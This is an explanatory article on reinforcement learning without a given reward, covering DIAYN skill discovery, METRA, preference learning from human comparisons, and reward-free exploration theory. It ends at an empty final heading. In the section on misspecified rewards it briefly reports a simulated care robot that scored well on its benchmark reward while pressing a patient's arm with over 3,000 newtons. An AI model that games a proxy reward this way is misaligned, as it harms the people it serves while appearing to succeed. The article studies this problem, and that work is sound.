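# Reinforcement learning with an unknown reward: skills learned without a reward function, and reward uncertainty as a guide to exploration

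## What it means to train an agent without a given reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a program that controls a robot or plays a game, learns by trial and error. When the agent acts, its environment changes and it receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. The rule that produces the rewards is called the reward function, and textbooks assume it is given. In practice, it may not exist yet when training has to start, people may still be working out what it should be, or someone may have written it incorrectly. Researchers have developed methods for training agents in all of these cases, and several of them rely on estimating how uncertain the agent is about its reward.

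### A robot arm at a door

Opening a closed door is one of the 50 tasks in Meta-World, a widely used collection of simulated jobs for a single robot arm. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas et al., 2025) gives the standard definitions for describing such a task. Time runs in discrete steps. At each step t, the agent receives a state, s_t, which describes the situation. For the arm, this is a list of 39 numbers giving the position of the gripper and how far it is open, the position and orientation of up to two objects, the same quantities one step earlier, and the location of the goal. The agent responds with an action, a_t, of four numbers. Three set how far the gripper should move along each axis, and the last positions its fingers. The environment then moves to a new state, partly by chance.

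A policy, π(a | s), is the agent's rule for choosing actions: for each state, a probability for each action. The reward function R(s, a) gives every state and action a number. The return of one attempt is the sum of the rewards along the way, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

return = r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + … + γ^T r_T

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at step 100 adds about 0.37 to the return. The goal of training is to find the policy with the largest expected return.

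The agent has to try things to find that policy. Suppose the arm has discovered that resting its gripper on the handle earns a little reward. It can exploit this by continuing to rest there, or explore by twisting and pulling in ways that will mostly fail. Xue, He and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem with a humanoid robot in *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*. When the robot grasped the handle without knowing how to turn it, it was penalized for motor torque, hard contact and sometimes falling over, so the policy "unlearned" the grasp and stayed away from the door. To fix this, they saved snapshots of the simulation whenever the robot reached a new stage of the task, and started some later attempts from those snapshots. Exploration failed at the grasp without snapshots, but when they kept the 100 most recent ones per stage, the robot was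 reaching every stage by about 1,700 training iterations.

That robot had a detailed reward and lacked only experience. An agent with no reward has the same trouble finding the grasp, and when it does find it, it gets no signal that the grasp is worth keeping.

### Three situations

The true reward is the reward function that expresses what the people concerned want, whether or not anyone can write it down. An agent can be related to it in several ways.

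The reward may come after a period of free practice. The arm moves about in front of the door with no task, and someone later decides that the door should open, close or unlock, and supplies a reward for that. *Diversity Is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) describes this as an unsupervised stage followed by a supervised one. Since the practice does not depend on the task, one period of it can serve many tasks.

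In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person, the teacher, watches pairs of short clips of the arm and picks the better one. A program infers a reward function from these choices while the arm is still training, so nobody has to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled this older idea up to large neural networks, with a focus on tasks for which a person can recognise good behaviour but cannot necessarily demonstrate it.

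In other cases, the agent has a reward from the start, but the reward may be wrong. A reward is misspecified if it differs from the true reward in ways that change which behaviour is best. Doubling every reward, for example, is harmless because the best policy stays the same. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a simulated care robot whose job was to scratch a patient's itch. The robot scored well on the benchmark's own reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. In *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Eysenbach and Levine (2019) suspect that in most problems where people might want to apply reinforcement learning, the reward the agent receives is "an imperfect belief about the goal".

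A single project can go through all of these conditions. The arm first practises without a reward, its engineers then collect comparisons, and the reward they infer from those comparisons is slightly wrong.

### Why nobody simply supplies the reward

Reward functions are hard to write, even for opening a door. Xue and colleagues divided the job into six stages, from walking up to the door to passing through it, and their reward for the first phase of training has 33 terms, each with a weight set by hand. One term rewards the robot for pressing the handle down, and another rewards it for letting go once the door is swinging. McLean and colleagues recount that *Meta-World*'s designers first wrote one reward function for moving an object past a wall and adapted it to the other tasks, but on some of those tasks no amount of training on the reward led to a high success rate. The designers then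 wrote 50 mostly separate functions, with which a standard algorithm reaches roughly 90 per cent success on at least 45 of the 50 tasks. Designers of door-opening robots still do much of this work from scratch, and *Video2DoorTraversal* (2026) lists task-specific rewards among the things such systems typically rely on.

Large language models now write reward functions too, and according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, these usually far surpass human-written ones. The process is still trial and error, a cycle of proposing a reward, training a policy on it, looking at the behaviour and revising the reward. In one run on a button-pressing task, a model wrote eight candidate rewards that all passed the initial checks, but the policies trained on them had success rates ranging from zero to 89 per cent.

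Having a person score the behaviour directly would take too much time. Christiano and colleagues point out that deep reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Their contractors took three to five seconds to compare two clips of one to two seconds each. At four seconds a pair, judging 1,000 hours of behaviour in two-second clips would take a person another 1,000 hours. Christiano and colleagues reduced the human time to between 30 minutes and five hours per experiment by learning a reward function from a small sample of comparisons.

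Even that is more than most researchers spend. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) notes that most robotics research on human preferences does not involve human judges, because of the expense. Instead, a script compares the clips using a reward function that the researchers already have. *SPEAR* (2026) calls this "an unrealistic training regime" and considers replacing the script with vision-language models, which process both images and text, though these also make mistakes and cost money. Much of the evidence about learning from comparisons therefore comes from scripts, which don't tire or contradict themselves as people do.

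Practice, by contrast, now takes very little time. Modern simulators run many copies of a robot at once on a graphics processor, which, according to *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026), has cut the training of a control policy from days to minutes on consumer hardware. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) reports training a humanoid to walk in a quarter of an hour. Skills learned in simulation can carry over to real objects. Xue and colleagues trained their robot entirely in simulation, and it then got through real doors in 83 per cent of attempts, compared with 80 per cent for expert human operators controlling the same robot.

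So the agent can gather plenty of experience but gets few judgements of it. This imbalance makes practice without a reward attractive. It is also why the success of a method that learns from comparisons depends on its feedback efficiency, which is how well the agent performs for a given number of answered comparisons.

### Entropy and mutual information

Two quantities from information theory recur in this work. Entropy measures how unpredictable something is. For an event with two outcomes, of probability p and 1 − p, it is

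H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Eysenbach and colleagues use logarithms to base e, so entropy is measured in nats. If the arm is equally likely to push or pull, the entropy of its choice is log 2, about 0.693. If it pushes nine times in ten, the entropy is 0.325, and if it always pushes, the entropy is zero. A policy with high entropy therefore keeps its choices random.

Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. It is the entropy of X minus the entropy that remains, on average, after one has seen Y:

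I(X; Y) = H[X] − H[X | Y]

Suppose the arm has two skills. A skill is a policy selected by an extra input z, so one network can hold many distinct behaviours. A fair coin picks the skill, and an observer sees only the gripper's position. The mutual information between skill and position is the entropy of the skill, log 2 ≈ 0.693, minus the entropy that remains once the position is known. If one skill keeps the gripper to the left of the handle and the other keeps it to the right, the position identifies the skill, so no entropy remains and the mutual information is 0.693. If both skills visit the same positions equally often, the mutual information is zero. If the observer can identify the skill correctly nine times in ten, whichever side the gripper is on, the remaining entropy is 0.325 and the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. Mutual information can never exceed the entropy of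 the skill, so its maximum is log 2 for two equally likely skills and log 50, about 3.9, for 50.

### Ignorance and noise

A program that predicts which of two clips a teacher will prefer faces two kinds of uncertainty. The teacher sometimes makes mistakes, and the program can learn from more data how often this happens, but not when the next mistake will come. Statisticians call this noise aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin word for dice. The program may also have seen too few choices to know what the teacher wants. This lack of knowledge is epistemic uncertainty, and *JUCAL* (2026) states the usual expectation that it shrinks as training data accumulate. Reward uncertainty is epistemic uncertainty about the true reward.

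Whether uncertainty counts as chance or missing knowledge depends partly on the model. A coin toss is normally treated as pure chance, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance. A teacher's apparent slips may also have a cause that the program did not record, such as a door banging.

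The standard decomposition uses both quantities from above. Write Y for the teacher's next answer, D for the answers so far, and J for the unknown fact about what the teacher wants. Then

H[Y | D] = H[Y | J, D] + I(J; Y | D)

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the noise that would remain if J were known, and the mutual information is the part due to not knowing J. Suppose J is whether the teacher wants the door opened gently or briskly, with even odds, and the next question is a direct comparison of the two. If the teacher always answers truthfully, all 0.693 nats come from not knowing J. If the teacher gives the wrong answer one time in ten, 0.325 nats are noise and 0.368 come from not knowing J.

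More data does not always reduce the ignorance. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, with a construction that closely matches the door example. Suppose that every clip so far shows the arm waving on the far side of the room, where the teacher has no preference and picks at random. Even from a million such comparisons, we would learn nothing about whether the teacher prefers gentle or brisk. One comparison of the arm at the handle removes the ignorance entirely if the teacher is reliable. If the teacher errs one time in ten, Young's bound puts the remaining ignorance below 0.6^k nats after k comparisons at the handle, which is under 0.01 after ten. The arm therefore has to reach the handle before the teacher's choices can be informative. This is the basic reason to explore while the reward is unknown, whereas an agent ordinarily explores to collect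 reward that the environment already offers.

### Three papers and an order of work

Eysenbach and colleagues asked whether an agent can learn useful skills without a reward function. They proposed DIAYN, named after the initials of their paper's title, *Diversity is all you need*. The method trains many skills together so that the states the agent visits reveal which skill it is using, while the agent acts as randomly as possible within each skill. They posted the paper in 2018 and published it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2019, so citations carry either year. In a separate 2019 paper, Eysenbach and Levine asked which problems are solved by maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for its return and also for keeping its actions random. They concluded that it solves problems in which the reward is hidden or variable.

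Because human comparisons are expensive, Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022) asked in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* whether better exploration could reduce the number needed. Earlier researchers had mostly tried to reduce it by choosing better questions or giving the agent a better starting policy. Liang and colleagues' method, RUNE, gives the agent a bonus for going where several reward models, trained on the same comparisons, disagree. They tested it on Meta-World tasks, including opening, closing and unlocking a door.

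Engineers who have a robot arm and a door but no reward function naturally start by letting the arm practise before anyone has named a task. If the arm must act before they know the reward, it spreads its attempts over the possible rewards. The engineers then ask a teacher to compare clips of its behaviour, fit a reward model to the answers, and use the model's uncertainty to steer the arm towards behaviour the teacher has not yet judged. Because the fitted reward will be wrong somewhere, they also limit how far the arm can exploit the errors.

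## Learning skills before any reward exists

Without a reward, a robot arm in front of a door has nothing to learn from, because every policy receives the same total. DIAYN supplies a substitute reward that the program can calculate itself. A second network estimates from the state which skill is running, and the arm receives more reward when the estimate is right.

### The objective

Write S for the state the arm is in, A for its action and Z for the skill, which the program draws at random from a distribution p(z). Eysenbach and colleagues maximise

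F = I(S; Z) + H[A | S] − I(A; Z | S)

I(S; Z) is large when the skill determines where the arm goes. H[A | S] is the entropy of the action for a mixture of all the skills. I(A; Z | S) measures how much the action reveals about the skill when the state is already known, and it is subtracted from the total. Without that subtraction, the total could be high simply because each skill took a different fixed action, making the mixture look random. The paper distinguishes skills by states rather than actions because some actions have no visible effect. If a robot arm grips a cup without moving it, an onlooker cannot tell whether the grip is gentle or hard.

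By the definition of mutual information,

I(S; Z) = H[Z] − H[Z | S]

I(A; Z | S) = H[A | S] − H[A | S, Z]

Put these into F and H[A | S] cancels, which leaves

F = H[Z] − H[Z | S] + H[A | S, Z]

H[Z] is largest when all skills are equally likely. Eysenbach and colleagues fix p(z) to be uniform, so for N skills this term is a constant, log N. The term −H[Z | S] is highest when the skill can be identified from the state, and H[A | S, Z] is highest when each skill acts at random. The last two terms conflict, because a skill that moves randomly near the states another skill visits will stray into them and become hard to recognise. To be both random and recognisable, a skill has to keep well away from the others.

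### From the objective to a reward

To calculate H[Z | S] exactly, one would need the true probability p(z | s) of each skill given the state, and therefore how often every skill visits every state. DIAYN trains a network, the discriminator q(z | s), to estimate it. For any discriminator,

E[log p(z | s)] − E[log q(z | s)] = E[KL(p(· | s) ‖ q(· | s))] ≥ 0

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between two distributions and is never negative. Replacing p(z | s) with q(z | s) can therefore only lower the objective:

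F ≥ H[A | S, Z] + E[log q(z | s) − log p(z)]

Position identifies the two skills at the door nine times in ten, so the mutual information is 0.368. An underconfident discriminator that gives the likelier skill a probability of 0.7 produces an estimate of 0.25, and an overconfident one that gives it 0.99 produces 0.22. Only the correct probability, 0.9, recovers the full 0.368, so training the discriminator tightens the bound.

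The quantity inside the expectation is the reward for each step:

r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

With two equally likely skills and q = 0.9 for the skill that is running, the reward is log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59. In the one case in ten where the position indicates the wrong skill, q is 0.1 and the reward is log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61. The average over all ten cases is 0.368, the same as the mutual information. At chance, q is 0.5 and the reward is 0. The maximum reward is log 2, about 0.69. With 50 skills, it rises to log 50, about 3.9, as does the maximum mutual information.

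The constant term log p(z) matters when an agent can end the episode, because log q on its own is never positive. The hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, ends the episode by falling over. Without the constant, at q = 0.9, it would receive a reward of −0.105 per step, or −105 over a full episode of 1,000 steps, so the best policy would be to fall immediately. With the constant, staying up earns a positive reward whenever the discriminator does better than chance.

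### The training loop

At the start of each episode, the program draws a skill z and keeps it until the episode ends. At each step, the policy network takes the state with z appended and returns an action, the environment moves to its next state, and the discriminator's output determines the reward. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard maximum-entropy algorithm, updates the policy, and its bonus for random actions accounts for the H[A | S, Z] term. The discriminator trains as an ordinary classifier that predicts the current skill from the visited states.

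Since nothing in this loop refers to a task, the skills first differ by accident. Suppose skill 1 leaves the gripper to the left of the handle slightly more often than skill 2 does, and the discriminator learns to assign skill 1 a probability of 0.55 there. Being on the left now gives skill 1 a reward of 0.10 and skill 2 a reward of about -0.11. Training moves each skill towards its own side, the discriminator becomes more certain, and the rewards grow.

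Both networks are trained to make the skills easier to identify, so improving one should not undo the other's progress, the way it does in methods that set two networks against each other. Eysenbach and colleagues found that the random seed had little effect on the results. They had to choose the weight on randomness, α, by trial and settled on 0.1. In a test with a point moving in a box, skills trained with a small α travelled far in different directions but left much of the box unexplored. With a larger α, the skills covered more of the box, but an even larger α made them hard to tell apart.

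In a grid of N × N cells, where the agent can step up, down, left or right, the optimum can be worked out by hand. Suppose two skills divide the cells evenly, such as into top and bottom halves, and each roams uniformly within its half. They never share a cell, so H[Z | S] is zero and the mutual information reaches its maximum of log 2. The skills lose some randomness in their actions only at the border, where they must avoid stepping across. Eysenbach and colleagues show that this leaves the objective within log(4)/(2N) of its best possible value, or 0.07 nats on a 10 × 10 grid. Shorter borders reduce this loss, so DIAYN favours dividing the space at bottlenecks, such as a doorway between two rooms.

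### Choices behind the method

The closest earlier method to DIAYN, *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016), also rewarded an agent for behaviour that let an observer infer which skill it had chosen. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) describes the algorithm, which learns the distribution over skills together with the skills themselves. Its discriminator uses only the first and last states of an episode, whereas DIAYN's uses every state and so gives the policy a reward at every step.

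Eysenbach and colleagues argue that learning the distribution makes the rich richer. They derive the best learned prior for a given discriminator,

p(z) ∝ exp(E[log q(z | s)])

If the discriminator always gives one skill a probability of 0.9 and another 0.5, this prior gives the first skill 64 per cent of the practice and the second 36 per cent. The weaker skill trains less, so it falls further behind and gets even less practice. In experiments with 50 skills, learning the prior cut the effective number of skills, exp(H[Z]), by a factor of ten. The experimenters made this comparison by replacing the fixed prior in their own code with a learned one, which isolates the effect of the prior but does not test the 2016 system as its designers built it.

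DIAYN shares another weakness of the earlier method. When an agent enters a new state, the discriminator has not yet learned to link that state to any skill. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* explains that the reward then penalises the agent for the discovery. With 50 skills, an agent that receives a reward of 3.8 per step in familiar states might receive about zero in new ones. To address its training difficulties, *Variational Intrinsic Control* introduces a second algorithm that drops the separate skill variable and counts how many of the agent's action choices the final observation can distinguish.

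A fixed, uniform prior has its own drawback, since it gives finished skills as much practice as unfinished ones. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Skill Discovery via Regret-Aware Optimization*, replaced it with a learned generator that proposes the skills whose value rose most in the latest round of training. They call this rise regret, although it is only a proxy for the gap between the current policy and the best one. Unlike the 2016 prior, the generator moves practice away from skills that have stopped improving. They also keep a population of past generators because, with only one, the agent forgot old skills. In high-dimensional environments, the method did about 15 per cent better than existing ones when the skills were used without further training.

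The designer also has to choose the number of skills. More skills divide the space more finely. In a simple navigation task, the reward for reaching given goals rose with the number of skills, and in an imitation test 5 skills did worse than 50. But one network has to represent all the skills, so Eysenbach and colleagues had to enlarge theirs from 128 to 300 hidden units per layer.

Finally, the discriminator can be given a function of the state, f(s), instead of the whole state, so that the reward becomes log q(z | f(s)) − log p(z). For example, if f returns only the position of a four-legged robot's centre of mass, skills that differ only in how the legs move earn no extra reward. For the arm, f could return the angle of the door. This is a simple and powerful way to direct practice, but someone must already know which part of the world will matter.

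### What the skills could do

Eysenbach and colleagues trained DIAYN on three standard simulated bodies. The half-cheetah, a two-legged runner confined to a vertical plane, learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. The hopper learned to balance, hop in both directions and dive. The ant, a four-legged robot whose state consists of 111 numbers, learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, but it learned no skill for walking in a straight line.

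They then scored every skill with the benchmark's usual reward, which the agent had never received. Some hopper skills scored at least 1,000, while standard algorithms trained on that reward score 1,000 to 3,000. Some half-cheetah skills also scored high, but no ant skill scored higher than an ant that does nothing. Doing nothing scores about 1,000 because the ant benchmark gives a bonus for staying upright and penalizes effort.

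On all three bodies, policies that started from a DIAYN skill also learned the benchmark task faster than policies that started from random weights, averaged over five seeds. Two choices make the method look better in this comparison. First, Eysenbach and colleagues chose the starting skill by its task reward, so the selection used the information that was supposed to be missing. Running each of 50 skills for one full episode would take up to 50,000 steps of scored behaviour. Second, they left the pretraining steps off the learning curves, assuming that pretraining takes negligible resources or serves many tasks. That assumption is reasonable when rewards come from people and experience comes from a fast simulator. When experience is hard to collect, as on a physical robot, the curves do not show whether pretraining reduced the total amount needed.

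For longer tasks, Eysenbach and colleagues froze the skills and trained a controller to choose one at fixed intervals. The half-cheetah had to clear 25-centimetre hurdles spaced three metres apart, and its controller chose a skill every 10 steps. The ant had to visit five waypoints in order, at the corners of a four-metre square, and earned one point for each. Its controller chose a skill every 100 steps. On both tasks, DIAYN outperformed TRPO and SAC, two standard algorithms trained directly on the task, and VIME, which adds an exploration bonus. Restricting the discriminator's input to the ant's centre of mass improved the waypoint result further. None of the three baselines had a controller that keeps the same behaviour for many steps, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of the skills from the benefit of choosing less often.

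The discriminator can also be used to find the skill that best imitates a demonstration. The program picks the skill z that maximises the product of q(z | s) over the demonstration's recorded states. On the half-cheetah, this reproduced standing upright, flipping and landing on the face, but failed on a handstand. In a larger test with 600 demonstrations on simpler control tasks, the discriminator's confidence predicted how close the imitation would be, so a user could reject matches with low scores. However, those demonstrations came from another run of DIAYN with a different seed, and are likely to be easier to match than a person's.

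### Distinguishable but hardly different

Two skills on the grid are perfectly distinguishable if they split the cells evenly, but also if they stay in opposite corners. In both cases they never share a cell, so their mutual information is log 2. Only the reward for randomness favours moving around, and it is weak. On a 10 × 10 grid with α = 0.1, the even split scores about 0.82 and the corner pair scores 0.76, so an agent that has found the corners has little to gain by exploring the other 98 cells.

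Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) saw something similar in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation*, where they trained ten DIAYN skills in a maze for 250,000 steps. The skills' paths were clearly distinct, but none reached the right-hand side of the maze.

Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, trace the problem to the definition of mutual information, which contains no notion of distance. Two skills that hold the gripper a millimetre apart are worth as much as two that hold it a metre apart, provided that the discriminator can see the difference. METRA measures distance by time, as the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to another. It learns a map φ that places each state at a point in a small space, under the constraint that states one step apart lie at most one unit apart. A skill z is a direction in that space, and the reward for moving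 from state s to s′ is

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

Over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel and the rewards sum to (φ(s_T) − φ(s_0)) · z, the net distance travelled in the direction z. An agent that trembles on the spot therefore gets no reward, while DIAYN would reward it at every step if the trembling were recognisable. Since φ cannot place two states further apart than the number of steps between them, the agent can only increase its reward by reaching states that take more steps to get to. The same map lets the agent reach a goal without further training by following the direction from φ of the current state to φ of the goal.

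The change made a large difference to how far agents travelled. Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods on five simulated bodies and tasks. METRA was the first to learn varied ways of moving a four-legged robot and a humanoid from camera images alone, where DIAYN and the other skill-learning methods in the comparison failed. Among the limits they name is that distance in the φ space is the same in both directions, even when the travel times differ. For example, a door that slams shut by itself is quicker to close than to open, so φ has to use the shorter time.

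Researchers dispute whether this refutes the mutual-information approach. Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, including Eysenbach, argue in *Can a MISL Fly?* (2024) that METRA is closer to the older approach than it looks. METRA's code enforces the one-unit limit only on average, not for each pair of neighbouring states. In a trained ant, the squared distance averaged 0.988 but varied widely between individual steps. With the limit relaxed, METRA's rule for learning φ approximates a contrastive objective, which trains a network to match each movement with the skill that produced it and not with skills drawn at random. That objective is a lower bound on mutual information. METRA's reward for the policy is the same bound without a term that discourages exploration.

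Zheng and colleagues used this analysis to build a simpler method, contrastive successor features. It learns φ directly from the contrastive objective. A second network predicts the discounted sum of future movements in the φ space, and the policy chooses actions whose predicted sum points along z. The method performed about as well as METRA on most tasks. When they restored the discouraging term, so that the policy maximised mutual information alone, the agent failed to discover skills. Both groups agree that making skills distinguishable is not enough, but they disagree about whether a distance or an exploration term is what's missing.

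How many skills count as different depends on how similarity is measured. *VendiRL* (Lintunen, 2025) lets the user choose the similarity measure and scores a set of skills by its effective number of unique skills. When similarity was measured by how much the skills' paths overlapped, eight random skills scored 2.6 and eight skills trained using mutual information scored 7.6. Using the score as the reward, with other similarity measures, produced skills that headed off at different angles, moved apart from one another or varied in how widely they roamed.

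### Scores on a shared benchmark

*URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) introduced a common benchmark for pretraining without a reward. An agent first practises without a reward, then adapts to a task that has one. The benchmark has 12 tasks, four for each of three bodies: a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm called Jaco. None of the eight methods that Laskin and colleagues tested solved the benchmark.

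Xiao and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with two million steps of practice, 100,000 steps of adaptation and ten seeds per method. It included their own method, SD3, which rewards a skill for visiting states that the other skills rarely visit and adds a bonus for states that are new to that skill. It also included CIC, which combines contrastive skill learning with a reward for state entropy, or how widely visits are spread across states. The table gives the average score over the four tasks for each body.

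| Pretraining | Walker | Four-legged robot | Jaco arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 628 | 254 | 100 |
| DIAYN | 446 | 517 | 18 |
| METRA | 652 | 353 | 143 |
| CIC | 738 | 583 | 154 |
| SD3 | 723 | 687 | 149 |

DIAYN doubled the four-legged robot's score but left the other two bodies with lower scores than no practice at all. The arm, which reaches for and handles objects as a door-opening robot would, lost more than four fifths of its score. Part of these losses may come from the protocol, which starts adaptation from a randomly chosen skill, whereas Eysenbach and colleagues started from the best one. Even so, the arm's result is the clearest evidence that practice can hurt performance.

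METRA scored modestly on URLB, even though it beat CIC in the METRA paper's tests. Those tests mostly measured how far the agent travelled, whereas several URLB tasks, such as standing and flipping, depend more on controlling the body. The ranking of skill-learning methods therefore depends heavily on the downstream tasks used to compare them.

*Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reports near-optimal scores on the benchmark, which was previously out of reach, using camera images and an agent that learns a predictive model of its environment. The paper also notes that the environment is almost identical during practice and adaptation, which makes it easier for such an agent to learn how things work. A real door, for example, is unlikely to match a simulated one so closely.

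### When the starting point moves

Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, tested how well skills work when the starting position changes. They trained skills on a simulated humanoid that always started from the same spot, then trained a controller to use those skills to reach random goals. When the humanoid started from the usual spot, it reached the goal in 52 per cent of attempts with METRA's skills and 35 per cent with those of contrastive successor features. With random starts, METRA's rate fell to 4 per cent and that of contrastive successor features to 8 per cent. The policies had come to depend on absolute position, so the same z produced a different walk when the humanoid was somewhere else.

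Their method, GenDa, withholds from the policy the information that φ already captures, which includes much of the agent's location. It also updates the labels on old experience before reusing it. Each episode is stored with the direction z that produced it, but the same z corresponds to different behaviour as φ changes. GenDa therefore replaces the stored z with the direction in which the episode moved according to the current φ. Its skills reached the goal in 83 per cent of attempts from the usual start and 68 per cent from random starts. Park, Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the objective still favours large movements and hinders the small, precise ones that manipulation needs, such as turning a door handle.

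Other researchers let the agent discover skills while it learns a task. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) describes Wayfarer, an agent that learns slowly changing features of its surroundings and, without using the game score, trains one skill to increase each feature and another to decrease it. A separate network learns from the score when to use these skills and gradually replaces them with ordinary actions. On ten Atari games known for difficult exploration or delayed rewards, Wayfarer achieved the best results of any agent trained on a single stream of experience. The largest gains came in games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent has to explore for a long time before it scores. This is good evidence that skills learned without reward help an agent find rare rewards, although in these games a reward existed from the start.

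### Letting people shape the skills

An agent that seeks variety will also learn behaviour that nobody wants, such as falling on its face. To prevent this, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, use human feedback during the practice stage. Their earlier methods, CDP and HaSD, relied on a person comparing pairs of behaviours. Comparisons work less well when the person wants several kinds of behaviour, because it makes little sense to ask whether a good jump is better than a good run. In the new method, SRSD, the person labels each segment of behaviour, for example as "running" or "jumping", or marks it as irrelevant. A network learns to predict these labels, and each skill earns a reward for behaviour that fits its assigned category.

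Hussonnois and colleagues prove that the chance that a comparison is informative shrinks in proportion to one over the number of categories, while the chance that a label is informative does not shrink as categories are added. In a navigation test with 2 to 16 target regions, skills trained on comparisons began to miss regions once there were four, while skills trained on labels kept covering them. When the program picked segments at random, only 2 per cent of the hopper's labels named a relevant behaviour. It therefore used its own predictions to pick segments likely to be relevant, which raised the share above half for every body.

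Most of these results come from runs with 1,400 simulated labels each. With only 40 labels, the skills still did better, without further training, than those learned by a method that used no feedback. In the one test with people, the researchers gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes on the navigation task with four regions. The resulting skills looked much like those from simulated labels, even though the two sets of labels disagreed 30 per cent of the time. People unfamiliar with the task might do worse. The method also assumes that someone can name the useful categories during practice, an assumption DIAYN does not make.

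Eysenbach and colleagues suggest a lighter role for people, who could choose among finished skills, but they did not test this. A person could compare two skills at a time, discarding the worse, until only one is left. Each comparison removes one skill, so 50 skills take 49 comparisons. If each comparison takes four seconds, as was typical for the short clips used by Christiano and colleagues, the whole process takes a little over three minutes.

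The person's mistakes can eliminate the best skill, which has to win five or six comparisons in a row in a bracket of 50. If the person errs one time in ten, the best skill wins the bracket with a probability of only 53 to 59 per cent. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises this to between 84 and 87 per cent and requires at most 147 comparisons.

Even without mistakes, the knockout finds only the best skill in the set. A person who wanted the ant to walk straight ahead would end up with one that walks in a curve, and more comparisons would not help. A larger set offers more choice, but a later proof shows that skills learned by maximising mutual information cannot include the best policy for every possible reward. If no skill is good enough, the agent has to train further, which requires a reward.

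## What practice without a reward can guarantee

DIAYN has no test for when the arm has practised enough, and benchmark scores do not show which later rewards the practice will help with. Theorists have answered both questions for small, idealised worlds. Their answers depend on what the agent keeps from its practice, which can be a record of how the world responds, a set of skills, or one policy that takes the reward as an input.

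### Explore first, plan later

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) splits learning into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent runs K episodes of H steps each and records its states and actions, without any reward. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function and must compute a good policy using only that record. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1, so the total for an episode is at most H. A policy is ε-optimal if its expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. The exploration phase was long enough if, with high probability, the agent can find an ε-optimal policy for every reward function, even one that an adversary designs after seeing the record.

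*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives examples of where this would help. An engineer may want one robot arm to do dozens of jobs without exploring again for each, or a regulator may want to judge a system by several safety criteria after the data have been collected.

The same recorded experience can serve many rewards because the reward does not affect the environment's transitions. The agent estimates the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ by dividing the number of times this happened by the number of times it took a in s. If, for a given reward, the resulting model predicts every policy's return to within ε/2, then the policy with the highest predicted return is ε-optimal in the real environment. This is because the model overestimates that policy's return by at most ε/2 and underestimates the optimal policy's return by at most ε/2.

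Some states are so hard to reach that no agent could collect enough data about them. Jin and colleagues call a state δ-significant at step h if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least δ, and they show that the agent can neglect the rest. With S states and H steps per episode, there are at most SH insignificant combinations of state and step. Each occurs with probability below δ and can change an episode's total reward by at most H, so together they change the expected total by less than SH²δ. Setting δ = ε/(2SH²) keeps this below ε/2. With 10 states, 10 steps and ε = 0.2, δ is 0.0001, so the agent can ignore a state at a given step if every policy would reach it at that step less than once in 10,000 episodes on average.

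The agent learns to reach the significant states one at a time. It gives itself a temporary reward of 1 for being in state s at step h and 0 otherwise, and uses a standard algorithm to learn to get there. It stores the policies it tried, altered to act at random on reaching s so that every action gets tried. It then draws policies at random from this collection and records what happens. In the resulting data, every action in every significant state appears at least 1/(2SAH) times as often as under any policy, where A is the number of actions. With four actions, this fraction is 1/800.

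Random movement gives no such coverage. In *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020) put an agent in the middle of a chain of 31 states, with 20 steps per episode and a 10% chance that each move went the wrong way. An agent moving at random failed to reach the ends, since a 20-step random walk reaches a given end only about once in 2,500 episodes. Their algorithm explored the whole chain, and its estimates were nearly as accurate as those of an agent allowed to sample any state directly.

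Aiming for evenly spread visits is not ideal either. According to Jin and colleagues, an earlier algorithm that maximises the entropy of the visited states needs a number of episodes that grows with S⁵. In *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, Ridel and Cohen (2026) instead aim to maximise the sum of the logarithms of the visit probabilities. The logarithm falls without limit as a probability approaches zero, so this objective heavily penalises neglecting any state and action the agent could have reached.

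### How many episodes

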